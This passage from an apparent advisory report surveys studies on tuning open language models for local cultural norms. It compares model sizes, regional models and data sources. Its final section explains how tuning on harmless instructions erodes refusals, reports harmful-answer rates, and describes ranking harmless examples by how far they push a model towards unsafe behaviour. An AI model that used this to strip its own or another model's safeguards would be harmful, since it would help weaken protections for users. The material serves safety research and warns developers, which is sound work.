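Tuning reduced the distance by 0.028 for the 7B Qwen, 0.025 for the 14B and 0.032 for the 32B. Cao and colleagues report no clear trend with size. The larger Vicuna did somewhat better than the smaller one. Among the tuned models, the chat version of the 8B Llama 3 did best, although it had been the worst before tuning.

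Most of the improvement had little to do with which country the prompt named. When the prompt named the wrong country, the tuned 32B model's distance rose only from 0.078 to 0.082, still far below the untuned model's 0.110. The models had mainly learned how people in general spread their answers over survey options. Naming the right country reduced the distance by between 0.004 and 0.009 in every model, and by no more at 32B than at 7B.

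The Llama chat model did worse on new questions than on new countries. Its distance was 0.053 to 0.060 on familiar questions in countries it had not trained on, and 0.067 to 0.080 on unfamiliar questions. This is a drawback for a ministry, because its citizens will ask about far more subjects than any survey covers.

This is the cleanest comparison of sizes here, but it excludes models above 32B, which the researchers could not afford to tune. It also covers only a narrow task, predicting national percentages, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the tuned models would be less biased in general use.

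### Qwen3.5 at 4B and 9B

Muthugala and colleagues also compared models within a family, using a test that is a little closer to conduct. They tuned the 4B and 9B base models of Qwen3.5 and the 8B base model of Aya Expanse, a multilingual family from the company Cohere. They trained each model for one pass on 120,000 of their Sri Lankan examples and 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. Each test question presents two statements, and the model has to choose whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable.

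| | Overall accuracy | English | Sinhala | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, untuned | 61.0% | 72.9% | 49.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 79.0% | 73.9% | 84.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, full tuning | 86.3% | 92.5% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, untuned | 64.5% | 72.6% | 56.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 73.6% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 1.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, untuned | 73.4% | 81.3% | 65.5% | 0.1% |
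| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 56.9% | 73.0% | 40.8% | 0.1% |

With LoRA, the 4B model gained 18 points and the 9B gained 9, so the smaller model ended with the higher score. But much of the gain came from following the format, because the untuned Qwen models often gave something other than the four permitted answers. If the scores count those answers as wrong, accuracy on the valid answers alone rose from about 74.6 to 79.5 per cent at 4B but barely changed at 9B, from 74.8 to 74.5, so the 9B model's gain came from answering in the required form.

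Muthugala and colleagues suspect that the larger LoRA models needed more than one pass through the data or a different learning rate. Either is possible, though the fine-tuning scaling law predicts that a larger model needs fewer examples.

They ran full tuning only on the 4B model, where it beat LoRA by 7.3 points overall. That lead came entirely from English, where LoRA gained just one point. In Sinhala, LoRA was 4 points better. One result per method is too little to conclude that LoRA suits Sinhala and full tuning suits English. Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA can match full tuning with well-chosen settings, which suggests that the English gap might be avoidable.

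Aya Expanse did much worse on the test after tuning, especially in Sinhala, which its makers do not list among its optimised languages. Invalid answers cannot explain the drop, because there were almost none before or after. The model was trained on explanations, but the test requires a label. It wrote the best English explanations of all the tuned models, so it had learned the training task. The test also includes cases in which two values conflict, while the training data has none. A ministry would do better to train on the kind of answers that its assistant will have to give.

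Choosing another model would have helped more than tuning any of these. The 31B Gemma 4 scored 95.3 per cent without local tuning. But a larger model did not always score higher. The 70B Llama 3.3 scored 72.7 per cent and Qwen3-235B scored 75.4, both below the fully tuned 4B model. Gemma's high score without tuning also suggests that the test measures general good sense as much as knowledge of Sri Lanka. Muthugala and colleagues note that many of the values on their list are widely shared elsewhere.

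### A ceiling on the gains

Multiple-choice tests can make a model look better adapted than it is. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) compared such tests with free-form advice. They used a language model to turn norms from the Cultural Atlas, a collection of country profiles, into scenarios. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands over a wrapped birthday present, which the host should put aside to open later. When told only the country, the 8B Llama 3.1 picked the right one of two options 75.6 per cent of the time. When it wrote its own advice, two other language models judged that the advice followed the documented norm in 58.2 per cent of cases.

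Arif and colleagues then tuned three models from different families on about 6,000 examples from 67 countries, with answers written by a larger model. They also tested the tuned models on eight countries that were not in the training data. All figures in the table concern written advice. "Resisted" means the model followed the real norm when the prompt stated a false one.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
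|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm, untuned | 58.6% | 63.9% | 73.7% |
| Followed the norm, tuned | 70.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% |
| Gain in points | 11.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Gain in the eight new countries | 6.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Resisted a false norm, untuned | 17.3% | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| Resisted a false norm, tuned | 5.7% | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| Resisted after training with false norms | 85.4% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

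The largest model, at 27B parameters, gained the least from tuning, though it was still the best of the three afterwards. It had less room to improve, but that does not fully explain the smaller gain, because tuning removed 17 per cent of its errors, compared with 28 or 29 per cent for the other two. With only three models, each from a different family, the results cannot show whether size is the reason.

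Most of the gain also appeared in countries the training data did not cover, so the tuning must have taught the models something general. Perhaps they learned to depart from the customs of English-speaking countries. Arif and colleagues found that untuned models default to those customs when the prompt names no country.

None of the models reached 79 per cent when the prompt gave only the country. Missing knowledge seems to limit them, because the tuned models followed the norm at least 99.6 per cent of the time when the prompt stated it. With the norm in the prompt, even the untuned models reached 93 to 95 per cent, well above any tuned model given only the country. A ministry could therefore gain more by putting a good list of local norms in the prompt than by tuning.

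The list would have to be correct, though, because untuned models usually followed a false norm, and ordinary tuning made them more likely to do so. When the researchers prevented the untuned Llama from using the stated norm while it wrote, it still gave the correct advice in 88.9 per cent of the cases it had answered correctly when given only the country. The way the prompt presented the false norm mattered more. The untuned models resisted the claim no more than 7.5 per cent of the time when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, but in 43 to 91 per cent of cases when the user expressed doubt about it. An outdated guidebook in the ministry's document store could therefore do more harm than a user who is unsure of the norm.

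### Survey answers at 9B and 70B

Ziaei's experiment is one of the few here to tune a 70B model. Ziaei used preference tuning to train both the 70B Tulu 3 and the 9B Qwen3.5 on 100,000 World Values Survey answers. Each training pair contrasted the answers of two people with different profiles. Ziaei tested the models on six questions that were not in the training data and counted how often each model's answer matched an individual respondent's.

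| | Qwen3.5 9B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers, untuned | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Matching answers, tuned | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| Spread relative to people's, untuned | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Spread relative to people's, tuned | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Tuning cut the 70B model's lead over the smaller model from 11.3 points to 4.9. Much of the smaller model's gain may come from learning which answers are popular, because always giving each question's most common answer would have matched 52.6 per cent of respondents. The 70B model did about five points better than that rule.

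The two models lost a similar amount of spread overall, but the tuned 70B model kept 0.76 of the human spread in five Western countries and 0.33 in seven others, while the 9B model kept nearly the same share in both groups. The 70B model's gap first appeared at the supervised stage of Tulu 3, before Ziaei's survey tuning widened it. The gap may therefore come from the model's post-training recipe rather than its size.

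One question asked whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The tuned 70B model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. This misrepresents Kenyan opinion, but most ministries would probably want a public assistant to give that answer. This is a reason to decide what the tuning is for before choosing how to score it.

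Ziaei also tried to recover the lost disagreement. Raising the sampling temperature to as high as 1 changed almost nothing. Sending one question in twenty to the untuned 9B model raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out set and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. For Nigeria, the spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36, so most of the disagreement among Nigerians was still missing.

### Kinds of training data

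In these experiments, training data often matters more than model size. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* tuned the 8B Llama 3.1 for tasks such as detecting hate speech in Arabic and spam in Turkish. One version learned from survey answers, and another from a set of about 1,000 examples expanded from those answers. A third learned from about 1,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote in the format of the task, using web searches about the culture. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms.

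| | Untuned | Cultural prompt | Survey answers | Expanded survey data | Task examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 61.7 |

The task examples gave the best score in every language, presumably in part because they showed the model what form its answers should take. Survey answers made the Chinese score worse. For Arabic, a prompt did almost as well as the best tuning and needed no training.

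The researchers repeated the survey tuning on a 70B Llama and found no consistent effect of model size. In Arabic, tuning raised the 8B model's score by 12.0 points but lowered the 70B model's by 1.8; the untuned 70B model already scored 65.1. In Bengali, tuning raised the 8B model's score by 1.0 point and the 70B model's by 4.2.

They also compared a separate adapter for each culture with one adapter for all five. When trained on plain survey answers, the shared 8B adapter did worse than the separate ones in four of the five languages, much as tuning Bielik for Americans made it match the Chinese less well. But when trained on the expanded data, the shared adapter did better in three. Separate adapters are a sensible precaution when cultures disagree, but the results do not show that a ministry always needs them.

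Training on varied survey data does not by itself preserve disagreement in a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues trained on the answers of real individuals, 20 per country, and took care to include varied responses. In the test data, people chose an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the untuned models chose a little over two and the tuned models close to one. The tuned models' most frequent answer was not always a popular one. After training on data without Americans and Australians, Qwen3-4B most often answered a question about attending religious services with an option that only 6 per cent of people had chosen.

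Reinforcement learning can narrow the spread of a model's answers further. Ziaei first rewarded the 9B model for matching the respondent's answer, with a smaller reward for a near miss, and the model hardly changed. Ziaei then rewarded each answer according to how common it was among people in that country. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points and the average distance from the survey fell, but the spread dropped from 0.73 to 0.21 of the human figure. A model gets the highest reward under that rule by always giving the most common answer. Cao and colleagues' loss does not reward this behaviour because it compares the model's whole set of probabilities with the survey.

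Adding the right examples can also repair a fault that tuning caused. Arif and colleagues retrained their models on data that included false norms and answers correcting them. Resistance to false norms rose above 85 per cent at all three sizes and was just as high in new countries. The models kept most of their gains, but they followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before any tuning, so they might dismiss a citizen who correctly describes their own community's customs. A ministry that adds such examples should test for this too.

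### The experiments side by side

These studies measure gains on different scales, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Model and size | Method | Training data | Change on the main test | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Bielik 11B | LoRA | Most common answers of five American groups | Distance from those groups −16.8% | Distance from Chinese groups +50.2% |
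| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Qwen3 4B | LoRA | Most common answers of five Chinese groups | Distance from those groups +13.9% (not significant) | Distance from other Chinese groups +27.6%, from Americans −13.5% |
| Cao and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 7B, 14B, 32B | LoRA | National spreads of answers | Distance −0.028, −0.025, −0.032 | Countries still differ less than in the survey |
| Muthugala and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B | Full tuning | Explanations of Sri Lankan values, general Sinhala instructions | Accuracy +25.3 points | None reported |
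| Muthugala and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B, 9B | LoRA | Same | Accuracy +18.0, +9.1 points, largely from fewer invalid answers | None reported |
| Muthugala and colleagues | Aya Expanse 8B | LoRA | Same | Accuracy −16.5 points | Sinhala fell most |
| Arif and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3.5 27B | Supervised | Model-written advice for 67 countries | Norm followed +11.8, +10.0, +4.5 points | Resistance to false norms −11.6, −12.8, −25.5 points |
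| Ziaei | Qwen3.5 9B, Tulu 3 70B | Preference tuning | 100,000 survey answers | Matching answers +14.6, +8.2 points | Spread −0.11, −0.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six models, 4B to 9B | Supervised | Individuals' survey answers | Agreement +1.7 to +11.9 points | Countries became more alike in all six |
| *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* | Llama 8B, 70B | LoRA | Survey answers | Arabic +12.0, −1.8 points; Bengali +1.0, +4.2 | At 8B, Chinese score −6.9 points |

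## What released regional models show

Models that institutions have adapted and released give a ministry a better idea of what a real project achieves than short experiments do. They are a poorer guide to the effect of size, because each builder chose the base model, size, data and method together. The clearest comparisons are between a regional model and its base model, which are about the same size. For models built for India, most of these comparisons favoured the base model. Two models built for Ukrainian users were 27 points apart on one test, but both were tuned from the same 12B model, so size cannot explain the gap.

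### A few suppliers

Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* summarises an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The essay's author helped compile the index for the Center for a New American Security. As of January 2026 it listed 50 language-model projects. Of the 40 that disclosed their approach, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and four did both.

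Some of the 23 projects that used an existing model used several, making 36 uses in all. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of these, models from the French company Mistral for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five. American companies supplied the model in nearly two-thirds of the uses.

A project that adapts a released model can only choose from the sizes its supplier publishes, and depends on the supplier continuing to publish. Meta has said its newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba is also signalling a more closed approach. If a ministry has to change supplier, the new supplier may not publish a model that fits the ministry's existing chips.

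The mix of suppliers is shifting. Only one project in the index used Qwen before 2025, but one more adopted it in each quarter of that year. K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates was one of these. No new project has chosen Mistral since Poland's PLLuM in February 2025, and European governments have increasingly trained their own models, such as Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA. A project that trains from scratch no longer depends on a supplier, but its model may have to be much smaller. India's BharatGen built Param 1 this way, with 2.9B parameters. Indian languages make up a quarter of Param 1's training data, while their share in large mainstream models is about 0.01 per cent, according to Communications of the ACM.

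### A Danish model trained on one machine

SnakModel, a 7B model for Danish, has the best-documented budget of the models here. Zhang, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2 7B on 13.6 billion words of Danish, then tuned it with LoRA on 3.7 million instructions and answers (*Lessons Learned from Training an Open Danish Large Language Model*, 2024). The pre-training ran for 93 days on one machine with four A100 chips, or 8,928 GPU-hours. At the $1.38 an hour used earlier for an A100, that would cost about $12,300.

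The run covered about 26 billion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10²¹ operations by the formula for full tuning. The chips therefore worked at roughly 11 per cent of their rated speed, close to the 9 per cent estimated for the much shorter tuning run on Bielik.

The hardware probably limited the model to 7B parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training of a 7B model takes 112 gigabytes of memory, and the four chips had 160 gigabytes in total. The next size up in Llama 2, 13B, would have needed 208 gigabytes. A 70B model would have needed seven times the machine's memory, and even if it had fitted, training would have taken about two and a half years at the same speed.

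Very few instructions had been written in Danish by native speakers. The Aya Dataset, which native speakers of many languages wrote, contained fewer than 100 Danish examples, so the team relied on machine translations, mostly from English. The model therefore learned to answer in Danish, but mostly from questions written for English speakers. Two of its eight tests are specific to Denmark. One covers the meaning of proverbs and the other uses official citizenship tests, so they measure local knowledge rather than opinion or conduct.

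Scores on both of these tests rose for the first 4,000 to 6,000 steps of pre-training and then levelled off. The run had 12,500 steps, so more than half of the computation, worth over $6,000, did little to improve scores on the tests closest to the ministry's purpose. The finished model still did better overall than Llama 2 7B and the other Danish models of similar size.

The layout of the instructions also affected the results. The team tried three layouts, and the average validation score ranged from 53.3 to 56.4. A technical choice this small could account for all of a three-point gap between two regional models of different sizes.

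Builders seldom publish their failures, which makes regional tuning look more reliable than it is. The Danish team mentions one failure, an earlier model called Munin. Other researchers made it by training Mistral 7B further on a billion words of Danish, and it seems to do worse than Mistral 7B. Others could test Munin because it is public, but a team that tried a larger model and gave up would usually leave no record.

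### Indian models and American answers

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models built for India and six global ones. All had between 7B and 24B parameters except OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size is not public. The study measured values (what people believe) separately from practices (what people do).

For values, they first placed each model on the two-axis cultural map described earlier. With plain English questions, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was, so an average American's answers would have represented Indian values better. The closest Indian model was Sarvam-M, which the company Sarvam tuned from the 24B Mistral 3.1, but Mistral 3.1 itself was closer still. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global ones about 20 per cent closer to India and the Indian ones only 6 per cent.

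The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Agarwal and colleagues scored each model's lean towards one country or the other:

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity of India to US)

Similarity is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The lean is divided by the largest lean possible on the question, so the result runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). With plain questions, no model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1.

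Before the division, the three largest Indian models, with 10B, 12B and 24B parameters, leaned significantly towards American answers, while the three with 7B or 8B scored close to zero. Weak models often give answers that resemble neither country's, which can also produce a score near zero, so these results do not show that larger models are more American.

One survey question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30 per cent said "very good" and 17 per cent "very bad", while 63 per cent of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, well above even the American share. Many governments might still prefer that answer, as with the survey question about wife-beating.

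The results on practices are harder to excuse. The table compares four Indian models with the models they were built from. The first two columns of results show accuracy on multiple-choice questions about each country's customs. The last column shows accuracy in judging whether someone's behaviour was acceptable in India.

| Indian model | Base model | Indian customs | American customs | Indian etiquette |
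|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% | up 1 point |
| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% | up 1 point |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% | down |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral 3.1 24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% | 61% → 35% |

In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with only the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 classified this as unacceptable, while Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable. All six Indian models together averaged 38.6 per cent accuracy on Indian etiquette when the prompt named only the country, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They averaged 49.1 per cent on American etiquette.

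Some of these changes are less certain than they look. Sarvam-M's two-point fall on Indian customs amounts to about one question, because there were only 46. Agarwal and colleagues asked each question 120 times, but a difference that small is significant only if every repetition counts as separate evidence. They also compared the Indian models with the chat versions of the base models, although many of the builders had started from versions without chat training, and they marked invalid answers as wrong. Part of the loss may therefore reflect weaker instruction-following, as it did in the tests of untuned Qwen models on Sri Lankan values. Sarvam-M's 26-point fall on etiquette is too large for one or two questions to explain, although it rests on just 29 scenarios.

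Knowledge of Indian customs depended much more on the base model than on regional training. Both 24B models scored around 80 per cent, while the smaller ones scored between 45 and 57. Size may be part of the reason, but Mistral 3.1 is more than a year newer than Llama 2 and Gemma 7B, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of general progress.

Agarwal and colleagues then had 115 Indians write short texts, such as an essay on their favourite food. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to those written alone than essays written with GPT-4o were (similarity of 0.575 against 0.559). For foods and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When a participant chose Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a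 barbecue, an American custom for the Fourth of July.

Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions still read like tourist brochures, with phrases like "spices that tell a story". A ministry that checked only for local names and dishes would miss this.

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The makers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions into Indian languages, much as the Danish team did. The researchers also note that small regional models serve as prototypes, and that companies such as Sarvam and Japan's Sakana are already building far larger ones. Those models will cost much more to build, and no one has yet tested whether more parameters would correct the American lean.

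### Four 12B models on the war in Ukraine

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) kept model size constant by comparing Google's Gemma 3 12B with three models tuned from it. Lapa and MamayLM are for Ukrainian users, and Saiga is for Russian users. MamayLM comes from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT.

The researchers asked about ten disputed wartime narratives, such as the claim that Ukrainians and Russians are one people. For each narrative, the model had to divide 100 per cent between the Russian state's position and the position supported by international scholarship and records. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian. An "expert" prompt required the model to list and rank the arguments first, and a conversational prompt asked for about three sentences on each side.

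With expert prompts in Russian, Gemma gave the documented position an average share of 70 per cent, Lapa 50.5, MamayLM 77.5 and Saiga 78. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the documented position 30 per cent and Saiga gave it 95. Lapa was also below the four-model average in English and Ukrainian, but by a smaller margin.

Kamińska and Klynina call this a paradox, because the Ukrainian model Lapa resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian model Saiga resisted it most. But MamayLM, which is also for Ukrainian users, did almost as well as Saiga. The result therefore shows that a model's intended users are a poor guide to its answers, but not that tuning for a community tends to backfire. The researchers suggest that Lapa's tuning data contained little political history and little Russian, while Saiga's may have included journalism that rebuts the disinformation.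 This is a guess, because they did not examine either data set.

The percentages are also a rough measure. In response to one expert prompt in Russian, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, but gave that position only 35 per cent. It gave 75 per cent with the conversational prompt. MamayLM was 8.5 points above the four-model average with expert prompts in Russian and slightly below it with conversational ones. Kamińska and Klynina repeated each question five times with random sampling turned off, so the identical scores are not evidence that the measure is reliable.

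The models agreed on some subjects. With the Russian expert prompt, all four gave 75 per cent to the documented position on the annexation of Crimea. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of legal documentation in the training text. Two of the models also gave the same answer word for word, which suggests that they were repeating something inherited from Gemma and that their tuning had barely touched the subject.

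The 27-point gap between Lapa and MamayLM is useful for the question of size because neither is a 27B model, so the gap does not come from the extra parameters of a model that large.

### A 671B model retuned on censored topics

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the 671B reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 further trained to remove Chinese government censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to build a detection system, which collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages. That is about a quarter as many examples as in the ministry's plan. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the company tested the model for evasive answers on more than 1,000 examples, and that its mathematics and reasoning scores matched the original's.

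Outside testers found the change incomplete. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports on tests of Perplexity's free version that March. In English, the model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than before. In Chinese, its answers were largely unchanged, and it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China "since ancient times". Perplexity had collected prompts in several languages, so a simple lack of non-English data does not explain this. The ministry should test its model in every language its citizens use, even if it tuned the model in all of them.

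*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller 70B version of R1 1776 answered politically sensitive questions at full precision but refused some of them when its parameters were rounded to 8 bits. Perplexity had fixed this problem in its own service by April 2025. China Media Project ran its tests before that fix and does not give the size or precision of the model it used, so rounding may have contributed to the answers it saw. A ministry that serves a rounded model to save memory needs to test the rounded copy, because the original model's results may not apply to it.

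The two versions of R1 1776 are not a fair test of the effect of size, because the 70B version derives from Llama 3.3 while the 671B version uses DeepSeek's own design, and outside testers did not ask both the same questions. The project shows that a tuning set of ordinary size can change a very large model's answers, at least in English.

### Data as the limit

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, offer an explanation for these disappointing results that does not depend on model size. They argue that builders train models on plenty of cultural material at first and very little later. They used a language model to label 5.6 million training examples from widely used public data sets by whether they contained cultural content, such as customs, food, holidays or social preferences.

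| Stage | Data set | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | CulturaX | 65% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Training to reason | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |
| Instruction tuning, written by a multilingual community | Aya Dataset | 68% |

Much of the drop comes from the subjects that builders now favour. Mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the labelled examples in Dolci and 89 per cent in OpenThoughts. But the share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88 per cent in pre-training to 49 per cent in Dolci.

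The drop is probably smaller than the table shows. The team labelled whole documents for pre-training but only the users' prompts for later stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention a custom than a short question is. The labels are also uncertain, since agreement between the model and human labellers on cultural content ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 across languages, where 1 is perfect agreement.

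Adding languages brought in more countries but did not raise the share of cultural content. India appeared most often in the cultural examples from both CulturaX and Dolci. If the Indian models and their base models learned from similar text, a shortage of references to India cannot fully explain their American lean. The text's writers and intended readers may matter more than how often it mentions India.

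Sahu and colleagues also ran tuning experiments on Tiny Aya, a multilingual 3.35B model from Cohere. They first tuned the finished model further on only the cultural examples in a translated version of Dolci. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on etiquette but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5.0 on mathematics. Selecting the cultural examples from a general data set was therefore no substitute for writing new local ones.

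The second experiment tuned the base version of Tiny Aya twice on the full data set, once with the data unchanged and once with each example labelled by cultural content, place, subject, task and language. The labels raised accuracy on etiquette from 65.4% to 73.4% and left mathematics unchanged. Accuracy on everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1.0 point.

This result does not fit well with the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*. Etiquette improved a good deal even though the labels added no new cultural examples, so the model must have got more out of the material it already had. Everyday knowledge did not improve, which fits the subtitle better, since a label cannot supply a missing fact.

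The experiments show that data preparation can matter a great deal at one model size. The team tuned only the 3.35B model, so the results do not show that data matters more than size. A larger model might learn the same patterns without labels, or it might gain just as much from them. Labels are cheap for a ministry to try, because a language model can write them and they add little to the cost of training.

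## Safety after tuning on harmless data

None of the ministry's 150,000 examples contains a dangerous request, but tuning on them could still lead the model to answer harmful requests it used to refuse. In the closest thing to a test of the effect of size, three Qwen3 models were tuned on the same harmless instructions, and the 32B model gave far fewer harmful answers afterwards than the 8B. Nobody seems to have run such a test on data about local norms, or measured the refusals in a local language.

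According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a few deliberately harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. They also found that tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of harmless instructions, weakened it. Their test set, HEx-PHI, contains about 300 harmful requests, and the harmful-answer rate is the share of replies that a second model judges harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know they are releasing a less safe model.

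### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned the chat versions of two models on Alpaca and measured how often the models gave harmful answers on HEx-PHI.

| | Untuned | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
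| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

More safety training beforehand did not prevent the damage. After training on 10,000 extra examples of refusals, the Llama model gave no harmful answers, but full tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to 59.6 per cent.

The full tuning was harsh, though, and cut the Llama model's score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, from 69 to 55 per cent after 100 examples and to 28 per cent after 5,000. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so a ministry would discard that last model however well it refused harmful requests. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice. Harmful answers became seven times as common, but the MMLU score fell only to 65 per cent, so someone who checked only general ability would probably have released the model.

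LoRA is not inherently safer than full tuning. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 Dolly examples they had selected as risky. On another set of harmful questions, the rate of harmful answers was 71 per cent after LoRA but 11 per cent after full tuning at a tenth of the learning rate. Cutting LoRA's learning rate to a fifth lowered its rate of harmful answers to 14 per cent. The size and number of training steps seem to matter more than the method, although smaller or fewer steps may also teach the model less about local norms.

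### How harmless examples overwrite refusals

Supervised tuning minimises

loss = average of −log p(token)

over all the tokens in the example answers. If no example contains a harmful request, nothing in this average depends on how the model responds to one. An update that makes refusals less likely costs nothing, so training has no reason to undo it.

Updates also tend to weaken refusals. Each example shows a request followed by a helpful answer, so training makes openings such as "Here is" more probable. The same parameters process harmful requests, so "Here is" can become more probable there too, in place of "I'm sorry". Suppose the model opens with a refusal 90 per cent of the time and complies otherwise, which gives odds of 9 to 1. If tuning raises the score of the compliant opening by 3 relative to the refusal, the odds of refusal fall by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the model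 refuses 31 per cent of the time. Once it has begun to comply, it usually continues.

This account fits what researchers have found inside tuned models. Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusal still rose through the layers after tuning, but the signal for compliance rose further. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut one tuned Llama model's harmful-answer rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two tuned Qwen models. The classifiers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 per cent accuracy but could no longer predict whether the model would refuse, so the models apparently still detected harm but no longer acted on it.

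Guo and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that the fault lies in the last layers. They copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the tuned one, which restored 97 per cent of the preference for refusing. But that state determines the next token almost by itself, so copying it would have restored the refusal whichever layer the damage began in.

A model can become unsafe late in training. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and used the difference between its parameters and the original's as a "danger direction". When they tuned Qwen3-8B on harmless data, its parameters drifted steadily in that direction. Its safety score from an automatic scorer fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. A ministry that finds a model still refuses harmful requests after a short trial run can't assume that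 it will do so after the full run.

### Three sizes of Qwen3

To find which harmless examples do the most damage, Wang and colleagues computed how training on each one would change the parameters of Qwen3-8B. They scored each example by how far this change pointed towards the harmful copy and away from a copy with extra safety training. They ranked the Dolly data by this score and tuned the 8B model separately on five sets of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest. They then used the 8B model's scores to choose training sets for the 14B and 32B models. All runs used LoRA with the same rank, learning rate and number of passes. The table gives harmful-answer rates.

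| | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 55.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 10.3% |

The 32B model did better than the 8B on every set. After tuning on the safest set, both were at 2 to 3 per cent, which suggests they had started from similar rates. The 32B model's better results are the opposite of what the elasticity experiments on smaller Qwen models would suggest.

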